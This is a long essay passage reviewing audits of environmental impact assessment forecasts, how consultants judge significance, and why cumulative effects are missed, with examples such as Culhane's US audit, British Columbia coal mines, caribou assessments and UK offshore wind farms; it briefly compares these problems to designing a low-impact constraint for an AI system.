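Even a precise prediction can't be tested if it depends on an event that hasn't happened, such as an oil spill. The auditors therefore asked first whether the stated conditions had occurred, and then whether the predicted effect had followed. They got most of their answers from local experts because they had little time to analyse raw measurements.

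These steps shrink the sample and bias it. The forecasts that remain are mostly precise ones about effects that somebody was already monitoring.

### Twenty-nine statements in the United States

Paul Culhane's audit, in the same volume, covered more projects. He drew 150 American statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then picked 29 for fieldwork, on projects including dams, highways, forest plans, power plants and housing. His team found 1,105 forecasts in them and audited 239 effects.

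Culhane had planned to measure each quantity before and after the project and test statistically for a break in the trend. The forecasts were too vague and the records too patchy for that, so he rated the cases one by one. He classed 65 outcomes as close to the forecast and four as complicated but basically accurate, which together make 29 percent. Another 64, or 27 percent, fell within the range of a vague forecast. Only 15 were plainly inconsistent. In most of the others, the effect was larger or smaller than forecast, or the data showed no clear effect.

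One of the 15 came from Newington Forest, a housing estate in Virginia next to a police firing range. According to the statement, "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983, some military policemen shot badly and hit several houses and yards with a few dozen bullets.

A forecast that sets an upper limit is easier to satisfy than one that predicts a specific level. Before blasting rock from a shipping channel near Boston, the Army Corps of Engineers promised that the nearest building onshore would shake at no more than 0.5 inches per second. Nearly every reading was less than half of that. One reached 0.53, which Culhane rounded down. He rated the forecast close, although it gave little indication of how strong the vibration would be.

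Promises of mitigation did better than ordinary forecasts. Culhane rated 22 of the 35 that the team audited as "close", a better record than the loose wording of such promises would suggest. The controversial forecasts did worst. None was rated "close", though these were presumably the forecasts that opponents and officials most needed to get right. Culhane also reported that the Aberdeen team had found a similar pattern of accuracy in its British sample.

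### Vagueness as a way to be right

The 64 vague successes include a forecast about schools. In 1977 the federal housing department assessed Shepard Park, a group of apartment blocks in St. Paul, Minnesota, and wrote that the school system had enough capacity for the extra pupils. The local school had about 300 pupils at the time, down from almost 600 at the start of the decade, so enrolment could have fallen further or doubled without contradicting the forecast.

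Most of the forecasts Culhane's team read were of this kind. Fewer than a quarter contained a number, and only 2 percent gave values over time. Only one of the 1,105 forecasts gave a numerical probability for its effect. A few predicted "environmental impacts" without specifying which.

Peter Duinker, in another paper from the volume, argued that forecasters should prefer a number that turns out wrong to a phrase nobody can test, because people learn about a system only when they can detect their errors. His example was New Brunswick's deer, which shelter in old spruce and fir in winter. Forestry companies forecast timber yields in numbers, but neither they nor the province forecast how many deer would remain under each cutting plan. The province instead set limits on cutting, such as keeping 60 to 70 percent of each wintering area under tree cover, and assumed that the deer would be all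 right if the companies complied. Duinker thought this was a poor way to look after deer. The herd can decline even if a company obeys the limit, and without a forecast, nobody has a predicted number of deer to compare with the actual one.

Culhane disagreed with the general claim. He thought the Shepard Park forecast was perfectly sensible, though maddening for an auditor, and that Congress had not ordered thousands of statements to give evaluators tidy data. He has a point about Shepard Park, where the school plainly had room, but a vague forecast does harm when someone later needs to check whether it was wrong.

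### Forty-four percent, twice

In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, Buckley (1991) excluded vague predictions and measured how far off each quantified, testable prediction in Australian environmental impact statements was. Their average accuracy was 44 percent, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The 44 percent figure is an average of scores for how near each prediction came, not the share of forecasts that came true. If, for illustration, the score were the smaller of the predicted and actual figures divided by the larger, a forecast of 10 tonnes of dust from a site that emits 20 would score 50 percent. Ten forecasts that all miss by a factor of two would average 50 percent, and so would five perfect forecasts mixed with five that score zero.

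Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate when they underestimated the severity of an effect. Their accuracy averaged 33 percent, against 53 percent when the effect was as severe as forecast or milder. On the illustrative scale, that is roughly the difference between an effect three times the forecast and one about half of it. Part of the gap arises because the second group includes forecasts that were exactly right. The two averages are consistent with the overall average only if somewhat under half of the predictions underestimated severity, so the forecasters do not seem to have been optimistic most of the time.

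The largest count comes from Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, who examined 865 predictions from 28 British projects using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit 488 of them. They judged 383 accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. That makes 79 percent of the auditable predictions, but only 44 percent of all 865. (The match with Buckley's figure is a coincidence.)

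The success rate for the full set of predictions could be anywhere from 44 percent, if none of the other 377 proves correct, to 88 percent, if all of them do. The auditors could not check these 377 because they lacked data for some, others were too vague, and some concerned a time that had not yet come. The 79 percent is a fair estimate for the whole set only if the unchecked predictions were as accurate as the checked ones, and there isn't much reason to assume so.

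The British result looks far better than Culhane's 29 percent, but much of the difference may come from how the forecasts were scored. Wood and colleagues accepted "nearly accurate" forecasts and set many vague ones aside, while Culhane put vague forecasts in a separate category. Counting every outcome in his two better ranks, including the vague successes, would have raised his total to 64 percent.

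### Three coal mines

A more recent audit, *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023), compared developers' forecasts of economic benefits with public records for three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the critical habitat of endangered caribou. The mines produced only 59 percent of the forecast employment and 34 percent of the forecast corporate tax revenue.

These figures matter because officials often approve a damaging project by weighing its benefits against its harm. If they estimate the habitat loss correctly but expect three times the tax revenue the province will get, they may still make the wrong decision. The figures don't show whether anyone predicted the harm to the caribou correctly. The sample is also small, and all three mines sold to the same volatile industry, so the percentages may not hold for other kinds of project.

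Culhane had found a similar but weaker pattern. Economic forecasts had a slightly lower average rating than his other three main types. The Corps had justified deepening the channel near Boston by predicting that bigger tankers would use it. The dredging went as planned, but the number of ships drawing 30 feet or more then fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the big tankers' main customer, a power station that the Corps did not control, closed.

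### Who was watching

Auditors can check a forecast only if someone recorded what happened. Culhane's teams found adequate numerical data for just 53 percent of the effects they audited, and only nine sets of numbers on biological effects across all 29 projects. He concluded that agencies did not systematically know the effects of their own projects. Twenty years later, *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) still described monitoring and auditing as two of the weakest parts of the procedure worldwide. The profession is still working on the problem, and in 2024 the International Association for Impact Assessment published Morrison-Saunders and Arts's *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* after consulting practitioners on a draft.

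Follow-up can also do little to test the predictions. *Review of validity of EIA predictions and recommendations*, one project's closing review published by the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department, acknowledges that measurements exceeded the limits but attributes every case to something other than the works. It concludes that the project complied with all standards and that the predictions were therefore accurate.

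The attribution may be correct, since a busy city has many sources of dust and noise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A project can stay within a legal limit while its effects are several times the forecast. If the contractor can attribute every bad reading to somebody else, no reading can show that the forecast was wrong.

The Aberdeen team's paper describes a better arrangement, in which monitoring starts before construction and continues both at sites the project is expected to affect and at similar sites it is not. If both sets of sites change together, the cause is probably something other than the project. This monitoring costs more and takes years, and it still covers only the quantities somebody chose to measure.

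### Effects that nobody forecast

A wrong forecast and a missing one need different remedies. If a hydrologist predicts that a stream will lose a tenth of its flow and it loses a third, she can improve her model, and she knows which stream to watch in the meantime. If the report has no forecast for a fen, she has nothing to correct. A catch-all constraint is mainly meant for missing forecasts, and a high error rate among the forecasts that were made is not evidence that missing ones are common.

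Assessors seem to miss few effects entirely. Culhane's teams interviewed 120 people who knew the projects and asked about significant effects that the statements had not predicted. They found three, two of them minor and beneficial. The statements had mentioned another five effects but understated them so much that Culhane didn't count them as properly anticipated. A reviewer from the Environmental Protection Agency had predicted one of these five, and the Corps had flatly denied it. Wood and colleagues found six unpredicted effects in 28 projects. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also considers, based on a handful of studies, that assessors rarely miss an effect entirely but often get its size wrong.

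There are good reasons to believe some of this. Culhane's team counted 188 types of effect in 29 statements, which averaged about 38 forecasts each. Most projects were of familiar kinds, such as roads and dams, and engineers knew from long experience most of the ways they go wrong. Other agencies and the public read the drafts and could add effects the writers had left out. Writers who feared a lawsuit also had a reason to mention every effect they could think of, if only briefly.

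However, the low counts may also come from how auditors search. The most adverse of Culhane's three surprises was at Tacoma Harbour in Washington State, where dredging stirred up toxic sediment. People suspected this only because later studies happened to show that the sediment was toxic. Without those studies, auditors would have counted the dredging as a project with no surprises.

An auditor who starts from the forecasts looks for data on the effects they predicted, and monitoring stations tend to be where the forecasters expected change. In the invented quarry example, the wells are all near the pit, so an audit would rate the hydrologist's forecasts as fully accurate. Interviews help, but people who know the quarry may not know the fen, and the botanist who knows the fen has no reason to be on a list of people familiar with the quarry. Culhane also preferred projects with about five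 years of records, but the fen took six summers to dry out.

In the same volume, Thompson and Wetzel describe an extreme case from before environmental assessment existed. The surveys for the first American transcontinental railway, begun in 1853, filled 13 volumes. The surveyors compared routes by gradient, snow depth, tunnelling, fuel and cost, and their naturalists revised the classification of North American mammals. They wrote almost nothing about how a railway would affect the animals. The railway divided the bison herds and sped their destruction, and by 1885 only a handful were alive in the wild. An auditor who tested only the surveyors' claims could have missed this. Anyone he interviewed would have mentioned the bison because their loss was so conspicuous, but interviews work much less well for slow or distant effects that nobody connects with the project.

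### Starting from the effect

Two sets of researchers started with the effects that occurred and looked for them in the assessment documents. Morrison-Saunders (1996), in *EIA auditing to determine environmental management performance*, recorded the predictions and the actual effects for six projects in Western Australia. Of 75 effects, the assessors had predicted 57 percent accurately and 29 percent inaccurately, and the other 14 percent were unexpected.

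Fourteen percent of 75 is about ten effects, or nearly two per project. The American and British audits found between one and two for every ten projects, excluding Culhane's five understated cases. This large gap suggests that the low counts depend partly on the method. But the higher figure comes from preliminary results on six projects, and the researchers may have differed in how small an effect they recorded, so the evidence is not good enough to establish a general rate.

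Hunsaker and Lee, also writing in the 1987 volume, compared accidents at four American energy projects with the assessments written beforehand. They chose projects where an accident had occurred and somebody had monitored the results, so their cases cannot show how often assessors miss an accident, but they do show how an assessment can come close to predicting one and still miss some of its effects. At West Hackberry, Louisiana, the government stored crude oil in salt caverns. The assessors had considered fires but expected only local ones. In September 1978 a seal slipped while a crew was pulling pipe from a well, and the oil that came up caught fire. One worker died, about 72,000 barrels escaped, and the fire burned for six days. It damaged the neighbouring marsh, which neither of the two impact statements had led readers to expect.

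Whether this counts as a missing forecast depends on how broadly the auditor defines the effect. The documents mentioned fire, but not a six-day fire that spilled oil into a marsh. If the categories are broad enough, almost every effect counts as anticipated, so vagueness lowers the number of missing forecasts as well as wrong ones.

Before the nuclear plant at Three Mile Island opened, regulators estimated that a large loss of coolant would expose the surrounding population to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem (the sum of everyone's individual doses). Estimates of the actual dose from the 1979 accident ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900. Hunsaker and Lee thought the agreement remarkable, because the plant's owners had not foreseen anything like the chain of stuck valves and mistaken shutdowns that caused the release. A forecast can therefore be roughly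 right about an outcome even when the forecasters miss the cause. The low probability stated for such an accident was more doubtful than the dose estimate.

Counts also don't measure how serious each effect is, a weakness Morrison-Saunders points out for accuracy scores in general. Assessors who correctly predict many minor, reversible effects but miss a large, permanent one will still score very well. The six surprises among the British projects could all have been trivial, or one could have outweighed the 383 successes. For a catch-all constraint, the size of the missed effects matters more than their number.

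### If the forecasts fail but the designs improve

Defenders of environmental assessment reply that accuracy was never its main purpose. Ortolano and Shepherd give the usual argument that producing the information forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps the people affected to coordinate. Culhane, who had documented many vague forecasts, still thought the American law had opened agencies to useful outside scrutiny.

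Morrison-Saunders provides the most detailed evidence for this view. In the six projects he studied, developers carried out 92 percent of 284 management actions, most of which they had proposed before construction. Thirty-one of the 75 effects needed a response, and managers responded to 28. In 18 of those 28 cases, the assessors had predicted the effect inaccurately or not at all.

A predicted effect may also fail to appear because the prediction led people to prevent it. Assessors predicted 150 or so effects that never appeared, and in about a third of these cases managers had taken steps that prevented them. At a mineral processing plant, the first stage had released foul-smelling gas because its pollution controls performed badly. The assessment for the second stage led the company to improve the controls on both, and the smell largely stopped even though output had doubled. An auditor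 who scored the prediction of odour as wrong would be marking the assessors down for helping to prevent it.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an error rate alone discredits the procedure. It is weaker evidence of how much the procedure achieved, because Morrison-Saunders had no comparison group of similar projects without an assessment. Companies may have fixed some of these problems anyway, to satisfy neighbours or a pollution regulator.

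It also applies only to effects that somebody notices. One of the six projects was a seven-metre-high dam on a brook where lampreys, which are eel-like fish, swim upstream from the sea to spawn. The assessors predicted that the lampreys would get past the dam by crossing the land beside it, but they didn't. Because the managers were watching the fish at their own wall, they saw the problem and were able to fill cracks in the wall, smooth its sharp corners and lay a mesh to guide the lampreys over. Later monitoring showed that this worked.

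## How assessors decide that an effect is not significant

Even an accurate forecast won't protect a stream if the assessors decide that the change is too small to matter. This decision about significance has legal weight in many countries, including the United States, where a finding that an effect is significant triggers a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Lawrence (2005), in *Significance Criteria and Determination in Sustainability-Based Environmental Impact Assessment*, described significance as the central test in Canada's federal assessment law of the time.

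A finding that an effect is not significant combines a fact about how much something will change with a value judgement about how much the change matters. *The significance spectrum and EIA significance determinations* (2015) treats the value judgement as one in which people acting for governments apply society's values. But the developer supplies the environmental impact statement, so the consultants who write it usually propose a finding first.

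Lawrence, who advised the panel reviewing a large gas project in northern Canada, described three approaches to judging significance. In the technical approach, specialists compare each effect with a threshold, such as a legal pollution limit, or score it against fixed criteria. In the reasoned approach, they argue from the evidence and the setting to a conclusion. In the collaborative approach, the people affected help decide what is important, and specialists assist when asked.

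An assessor taking a technical approach would check whether the pumps at the hypothetical quarry leave the nearby stream above its legal minimum flow. One relying on reasoned argument might argue that the stream's trout have survived lower flows in dry summers than the pumps will cause. In a collaborative assessment, the anglers and the farmer downstream would help decide how much lost flow is too much.

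The technical approach is the easiest for an outsider to check, though Lawrence complained that in practice it too often meant crude tables and unsupported judgements. Reasoned argument can account for circumstances that thresholds don't cover, but a reader can test it only if the writer shows the reasoning. Collaboration brings in local knowledge and values, but it may do less to protect a rare species that local people don't know about.

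### Magnitude against sensitivity

Consultants often combine ratings and judgement in a matrix. They rate the size of the change and the sensitivity of whatever it affects, then read the significance off a table. For the quarry, the table might look like this:

| | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small change** | Negligible | Minor | Moderate |
| **Medium change** | Minor | Moderate | Major |
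| **Large change** | Moderate | Major | Major |

Suppose the consultants count moderate and major effects as significant. The pumps would take 20 percent of the stream's summer flow, which is a medium change because the consultants have defined that as a loss of 10 to 25 percent. The stream has trout but no protected species, so they give it medium sensitivity. A medium change to a stream of medium sensitivity is a moderate effect, so they count it as significant.

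The assessors could reach a different rating even if the pumping stayed the same. If they set the threshold for a medium change at 25 percent, the loss would count as small and the effect as minor. If they rated the stream's sensitivity as low because the older quarry had already reduced its flow, the effect would again be minor. They could also take into account the company's promise to pump water back and rate only the remaining loss. Someone who reads only "minor" in the summary can't tell which of these the assessors did.

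In *Thresholds and criteria for evaluating and communicating impact significance in environmental statements*, Wood (2008) reviewed how 30 British statements handled landscape and noise. He picked them to show a range of practice, so his counts are only indicative. For landscape and visual effects, he found a matrix in seven statements and detailed written definitions in another eight. In 11, the writers did not try to explain how they had judged significance. Wood also warned that consultants who write their own categories can "raise the bar" by defining a substantial effect so strictly that no effect will qualify.

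Noise ought to leave less room for this, because official numerical limits exist. In one of the statements, consultants predicted that traffic would raise the noise level by up to 6 decibels, to 62.2. They compared this with a threshold of 68 decibels, concluded that the effect was not significant and proposed no mitigation. The consultants on another project used the same threshold but also counted any rise of more than 3 decibels as significant. Under their rule the first project would have failed. (The decibel scale is logarithmic, and a rise of 6 means about four times the sound energy.)

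The first team applied its threshold correctly, but the choice of threshold determined the result. The team used 68 decibels, the level at which homes qualified for an insulation grant, which is a poor guide to whether residents will mind the traffic.

### Ten assessments in British Columbia

Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, read ten recent assessments from British Columbia. They recorded how the assessors had judged each valued component, meaning anything an assessment singles out for study, such as a salmon run or a town's air. The assessors very rarely found an effect significant. They mostly relied on reasoned argument and judged fewer than 10 percent of the valued components against a numerical threshold.

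Sometimes they did use a threshold and predicted that the project would exceed it. In every such case they still argued that the effect was not significant. They gave these reasons, alone or in combination:

- the effect would be limited in time or area
- the baseline already exceeded the threshold without the project
- the model behind the prediction was uncertain
- a less stringent threshold was the right one to use

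Any of these arguments can be sound. Dust that breaks a limit for two hours a year probably matters less than dust that breaks it daily, and a model built to err on the high side will predict some exceedances that never happen. The baseline argument is harder to defend, because it makes new pollution easiest to excuse where there is already too much. Uncertainty could equally mean that the true exceedance will be larger, and the American regulations of 1978 counted uncertainty towards significance.

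The uniform result is more troubling than any one of the reasons, because at least a few exceedances should have stayed significant if assessors had weighed each on its merits. Gerald Singh, a member of the team, said in UBC News' *Industry-hired experts downplay impacts of major projects* (2018) that one would expect a pollutant predicted to pass a threshold of concern for human health to count as an important effect.

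Part of this may have a more innocent explanation. Consultants often work while engineers are still changing the design, so if they find an exceedance they can't justify, the company can move a chimney or fit a filter before anyone outside sees a draft. The exceedances left in the published report would then be mostly those the consultants could justify. A review of finished assessments can't show how often this happens. The ten assessments also rarely used thresholds, so they may not contain many exceedances.

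Hegmann (2019) attacked the review in a letter under the same title, objecting that it defamed practitioners, expected assessment to be a scientific enterprise, ignored how complex the work is, and overlooked the regulators who examine each project independently. The team answered that it was criticising an institutional conflict of interest, not corrupt individuals, and that complexity could not explain why every exceedance led to the same conclusion. It also compared the developers' reports with the regulators' final decisions and found that they agreed on significance in 93 to 95 percent of cases.

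That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because when almost every effect is judged "not significant", two people would agree most of the time even without consulting each other. If a consultant and a regulator each independently gave that answer for a random 97 percent of effects, they would agree on about 94 percent. The stronger point in the team's reply is that regulators depend on the developer's information and analysis, so an error in the report can lead to an error in the decision.

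### Sixty-eight statements from seven jurisdictions

All nine members of that team also worked on the larger review by Singh and colleagues, which covered 68 statements, ten of them from British Columbia. The two reviews are therefore not independent, but the larger one suggests that the pattern extends well beyond one province. The median statement reported two significant effects from the project itself and no significant cumulative effects, although the number of potential effects varied widely from place to place. When the team collected its data, authorities had approved 78 percent of the projects and rejected 4 percent, with the rest undecided.

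In about 13 of the statements (19 percent), the writers judged significance both before and after counting the mitigation measures that the developer promised. They classed 447 of the effects with such measures as significant before mitigation. After counting the measures, they reclassified 425 of these as not significant, leaving 22.

On paper, the measures had a 95 percent success rate, leaving 22 effects significant. A rate of four in five, which would still be respectable, would have left 89. Singh and colleagues found no statement among the 68 whose writers had assessed both how effective the measures would be and how uncertain that was. The writers assumed success even where published research gave reasons for doubt, as with replacing lost fish habitat. Only about 5 to 11 percent of measures had vague wording such as "where feasible", so developers were usually promising something definite.

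A short time horizon can make an effect seem insignificant just as easily as an optimistic view of mitigation can. Acid water can leak for decades or centuries after a mine closes, but eight of the nine mining statements covered only the short-term risk, mostly stopping between zero and four years after closure. Only the statement for a mine in British Columbia covered as long a period as the research on such leaks would warrant. All nine mines had plans to prevent or treat the acid water, but treatment tends to fail without upkeep, and an assessment that ends in year four doesn't cover who will maintain it in year 40.

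The writers analyzed combined effects even less. They explicitly considered whether effects might be synergistic (worse together than their sum) or antagonistic (less bad than their sum) in only 4 percent of the statements, and they considered adding the effects up in another 15 percent. In 53 percent they described a method that did not mention interaction, and in 28 percent they gave results without explaining the method. Nobody proposed additional mitigation for cumulative effects. The median number of significant cumulative effects was zero, which is not very reassuring because so few of the writers explained how they had looked for them.

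### Better projects or a lenient method

Assessors may find few significant effects because developers had already improved or dropped their worst projects, or because the method is lenient. To tell which, a researcher would need more than the count, such as the abandoned proposals and early designs, or measurements taken after construction of the effects that assessors had dismissed.

Early redesign can't explain what happened to the 425 effects, because the writers still judged them significant before counting the promised mitigation. The accuracy of the low count in those statements therefore depends mainly on whether mitigation works. The audits in Western Australia and the United States are somewhat encouraging, since developers kept most of the promises that the auditors checked. But a company can keep every promise and still not reduce the harm enough, and neither result comes close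 to supporting an assumed success rate of 95 percent.

The mining statements are clearer evidence that assessors can miss an effect because of their method. An assessor whose analysis ends four years after closure won't report acid water in year 30, however well or badly the engineers designed the mine. But this evidence covers only one kind of effect in nine statements, and the researchers chose that effect because they knew it could last.

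Evidence from other places is more limited. *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, a review of assessments in India, rated the evaluation of significance as the weakest stage overall. The rating applies to the quality of the reports, so a badly explained judgement could still be correct.

### When assessors do predict serious harm

*Extirpation despite regulation?* (Collard, Dempsey and Holmberg, 2020) examined 65 Canadian environmental assessments, decided between 1995 and 2017, that had at least initially predicted significant adverse effects on caribou. Governments approved 64 of the projects and rejected one, a gold and copper mine, because of concerns about water quality.

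In 60 of the 65 cases, the developer promised mitigation for caribou. In 12, assessors argued partly that the animals had already gone or that the land was already degraded. In four of those 12, Indigenous groups gave contrary evidence or objected that the project would hinder the herd's recovery. At the Brule coal mine in British Columbia, where little of the better caribou habitat remained, the assessment predicted the loss of all the moderately high-quality habitat in the area and of 65 to 100 percent of the moderate habitat, depending on the season. It still classed the effect as insignificant or minimal.

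*Can Environmental Assessment Protect Caribou?*, a study of Nunavut from 1999 to 2019, found that assessors there ultimately concluded in every case that effects on caribou were not significant. It lists mitigation and the strategic use of scale among the ways they reached that conclusion. Reviewers had initially rejected some of the proposals, so the process did delay some projects.

The newest review comes from Yukon, where a public board, rather than the developer, decides whether effects are significant. Cameron and Doyle's *Mining, Caribou, and Impact Assessment in Unceded Kaska Dena Territory, Yukon* (2026) covers 90 mineral exploration projects and two mines that the board assessed between 2006 and 2024. The board found significant adverse effects in 97 percent of the projects that overlapped with caribou habitat, almost the reverse of the pattern in developers' own statements. Yet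 it recommended approval for 86 of the 90 exploration projects and for both mines, and it considered nearly all of the harm "mitigable". The territorial government approved every project on which it issued a decision.

Giving the judgement to a public board may have changed the finding, but a promise of mitigation was still enough to get a project approved. Developers had written over half of the caribou measures themselves, as voluntary commitments, and the board acknowledged that it had no evidence the measures worked. Many approvals assumed that companies would restore the land after five to ten years. Often they did not, and the damaged land then became a reason to approve further projects. The board's maps also left out calving areas and some entire herds. Cameron and Doyle judge that the board wrongly found no overlap with caribou habitat in 14 to 19 percent of cases, so it never considered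 significance in those cases.

Cameron and Doyle want a pause in approvals across the worst-affected ranges, and the Kaska Nations, who have opposed several of the projects, reviewed their findings. Both facts could have biased the study. A more serious limitation is that Cameron and Doyle left out applications that developers withdrew before the board reported, and Collard and colleagues also left out withdrawn projects. Some of those may be the bad projects that an assessment is supposed to stop, so approval rates close to 100 percent understate how much the process prevents. Falling caribou numbers don't show how much it prevents either, because the projects in these studies account for only part of the habitat destroyed by logging, drilling and mining. The caribou studies do establish that once a project got as far as a decision, a prediction of serious harm to the herd almost never stopped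 it.

### Who interprets the threshold

A threshold does not restrain a party that is free to interpret it. In the cases above, consultants working for the developer could choose the threshold, define the categories, set the number of years, give credit for their client's promises and explain away results that exceeded the threshold. Even honest consultants can lean towards finding that an effect is not significant. If they call a minor effect significant, the client notices at once, because it pays for unnecessary mitigation and faces more opposition. If they dismiss a major effect, the damage may appear years later, when few people connect it with the report.

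Officials have a reason to lean the same way, because a finding of "not significant" spares ministers from having to take responsibility for approving a harmful project. Canadian law allowed the government to approve a project despite significant harm, and it or a province did so in eight of the 65 cases that Collard and colleagues studied. One was a coal mine in British Columbia. In the Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency's *Murray River Coal Project*, officials concluded that the mine, together with other activities, would undermine the survival and recovery of the Quintette caribou herd. They also expected significant harm to Aboriginal peoples' use of caribou, even after mitigation. The federal cabinet then declared the effects "justified in the circumstances". The officials' findings did not help the herd, but they meant that ministers had to take responsibility for accepting the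 harm.

Murray and colleagues recommend that governments make their own thresholds legally enforceable. Wood describes a similar approach in British planning guidance for quarries, which said daytime noise at nearby homes should normally stay below 55 decibels, with an exception for quiet rural areas. A planning authority could write such a limit into the permission, then monitor the site and enforce the limit. A consultant's opinion on whether 57 decibels is significant would then carry much less weight.

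Someone still has to choose what to limit, and a noise limit does not protect the fen. A low-impact clause for an AI system would have the same problem. If a verifier checks predicted impact against a fixed number, the system cannot excuse a breach by arguing that it is unimportant. But whoever chooses the measure and the baseline has the same freedom as the consultants who judged traffic noise by the rules for insulation grants.

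## How cumulative effects are assessed, and why totals are missed

Even a binding limit will fail if assessors check each project against it separately. Cumulative effects assessment is meant to prevent this. Canada made it compulsory in federal assessments in 1995.

The standard method has five steps. First, assessors choose a valued component, such as the trout in a river. Second, they set boundaries in space and time. These should be based on the trout rather than the company's property, and cover the whole stretch where the fish feed and spawn over several generations. Third, they list the other activities that affect the trout within those boundaries, including past activities and likely future ones. Fourth, they add up the effects. Fifth, they compare the total with what the trout can tolerate.

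Suppose a river can take 100 units of a pollutant a day before the trout start to die, and farms and factories already discharge 90. Six companies apply, one after another, to build plants that would each discharge 2 units.

| Plant | Its share of the limit | Total after approval | Rise over the river's present state | Rise since before the first plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 92 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
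| 2 | 2% | 94 | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2% | 96 | 2.1% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 2% | 98 | 2.1% | 8.9% |
| 5 | 2% | 100 | 2.0% | 11.1% |
| 6 | 2% | 102 | 2.0% | 13.3% |

Each plant adds 2 percent of the limit. An assessor who looks only at this increment can reasonably call it small, and would say the same of a seventieth plant, but one who looks at the total approves five plants and rejects the sixth.

The sixth company can fairly complain that its plant is no dirtier than the other five, and that older polluters account for 90 of the 102 units. The authority could make those older polluters cut back instead. The total shows that discharges must fall, but not who should reduce them.

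Counting foreseeable plants from the start makes this easier. If the first assessor knows about all six, she gets a total of 102 before any are built, and the authority can approve them all on condition that each discharges at most 1.6 units. Once five plants are running at 2 units each, the authority can make room for the sixth only by reopening permits it has already granted.

### When the baseline moves with each project

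Many assessors compare a project's pollution with the level already in the river on the day of the application. Each approval raises that level, so the same 2 units of added pollution look slightly smaller each time, falling from 2.2 to 2.0 percent of the existing amount.

Suppose a rule forbids any project from raising pollution by more than 5 percent over the baseline. If the baseline is the river's pollution level just before each application, no plant breaks the rule, however many the authority approves. If the authority instead fixes the baseline at the original 90 units and counts everything added since, the ceiling is 94.5 units and the third plant exceeds it. Even with the fixed baseline, the rule doesn't hold anyone responsible for the original 90 units.

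A moving baseline hides cumulative effects only when the rule limits change rather than the total. If the current level is 100 units and the limit is also 100, an assessor will reject a new plant that would add 2, because the current level already includes earlier discharges. But for most species nobody knows the limit, so assessors measure change instead. A low-impact clause for an AI system also limits change. If the system compares the world after each action with the world just before it, it can satisfy the clause thousands of times while the changes add up.

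### Six problems in Canada

In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (2006), Duinker and Greig argued that Canadian practice was doing more damage than good, because legally required assessments could let people believe that somebody was looking after a river when nobody was. They described six problems with the practice.

Two of these problems arise because the developer is responsible for the assessment. A company naturally asks what its own plant will do to the trout, but the trout's survival depends on everything that people do to them, and the company may not be able to find out what others are doing or planning. Duinker and Greig knew of cases in which assessors could not get other developers' plans, did not want to make them up, and so could not do a proper analysis. The company also wants approval at the lowest cost, and it may reasonably ask why it should pay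 to study the effects of other firms' future projects.

Ecologists also know little about thresholds, the points past which a population declines in a way that is hard to reverse. Assessors may then assume that there is no threshold, or that harm rises in proportion to stress. Some ask the public where the limit should be. Duinker and Greig thought this could work for social and cultural values, but not for ecological limits such as how much pollution a trout can survive.

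Duinker and Greig's fourth objection was to the usual layout of the report, in which assessors examine the project alone and then add a separate chapter on cumulative effects. This layout can lead assessors to conclude that a project with no significant effect by itself cannot contribute to a significant cumulative one. Duinker and Greig gave a counterexample in which fish in a stream are unharmed as long as users take no more than 70 percent of the low flow. One project would take 40 percent and another 35 percent, so either could go ahead alone without detectable harm. Together they would take 75 percent and devastate the fish. Neither project is small, so assessors would not have caught the problem by defining "small" more strictly.

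Duinker and Greig also thought most practitioners did not really understand cumulative effects. Researchers had sorted these effects into elaborate classifications (additive, synergistic, masking and so on). Duinker and Greig had published one themselves, but they now considered such classifications unhelpful because they made cumulative effects sound like a special kind of effect. They thought nearly all effects are cumulative and the task is simply to assess the combined stress.

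The last problem was how assessors treated future projects. They typically looked only a few years ahead, considered too few kinds of activity and tried to predict the single most likely course of development. Duinker and Greig wanted them to work through several possible futures instead, because nobody can say with confidence which is most likely.

They thought that past damage mattered mainly for what it could teach about the future, because no assessment can undo it. Many critics of assessment would reject this position. It is sound if assessors know the river's limit, since they then need to know only the current load. If assessors don't know the limit, the past is some of the best evidence of it. A trout population that has halved since the first factory opened is in a different position from one that has always been small, even if today's counts are the same.

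Duinker and Greig based their criticism on two decades of experience, not on a formal review of documents, and gave few examples. They did cite a 2001 review of 12 Canadian cumulative assessments, which found inadequate scoping and weak analysis. The later review by Singh and colleagues is consistent with their criticism but doesn't prove it.

### Nine offshore wind farms

In *Obligations and aspirations* (2018), Willsteed, Jude and colleagues scored nine environmental statements from the UK's largest offshore wind projects on 21 attributes, from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong). They read the general chapters on method and cumulative effects, and the chapters on fish, shellfish and life on the seabed.

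The developers described their own projects well. Their statements averaged 3.7 for how far the project's effects would spread and 3.4 for having a systematic method. They averaged 2.4 for the combined action of several stresses, such as noise and habitat loss, from the wind farm alone. All nine statements scored 1 for the combined action of stresses from the wind farm and other activities together.

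Assessors added up only effects of the same kind. They checked, for example, whether pile-driving noise from two wind farms would overlap, but not whether fish already stressed by noise would also lose feeding grounds to a different industry. They also carried over the verdicts from the main chapters. If each effect was rated "minor" there, they assumed, without saying so, that several minor effects could not combine into something worse.

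All nine statements also scored 1 for describing how the fish or seabed life would fare without the project. Developers commonly treated existing wind farms and other licensed activities as part of an environment to which wildlife had already adapted, and some warned that including them would be double counting. But these assessors measured only change from a baseline that already included the existing activities, so they never counted the earlier harm. The objection would be fair if an assessor had included the same activity in both the baseline and the list of additions. Willsteed and colleagues point out that the EU's EIA Directive requires developers to consider existing environmental problems.

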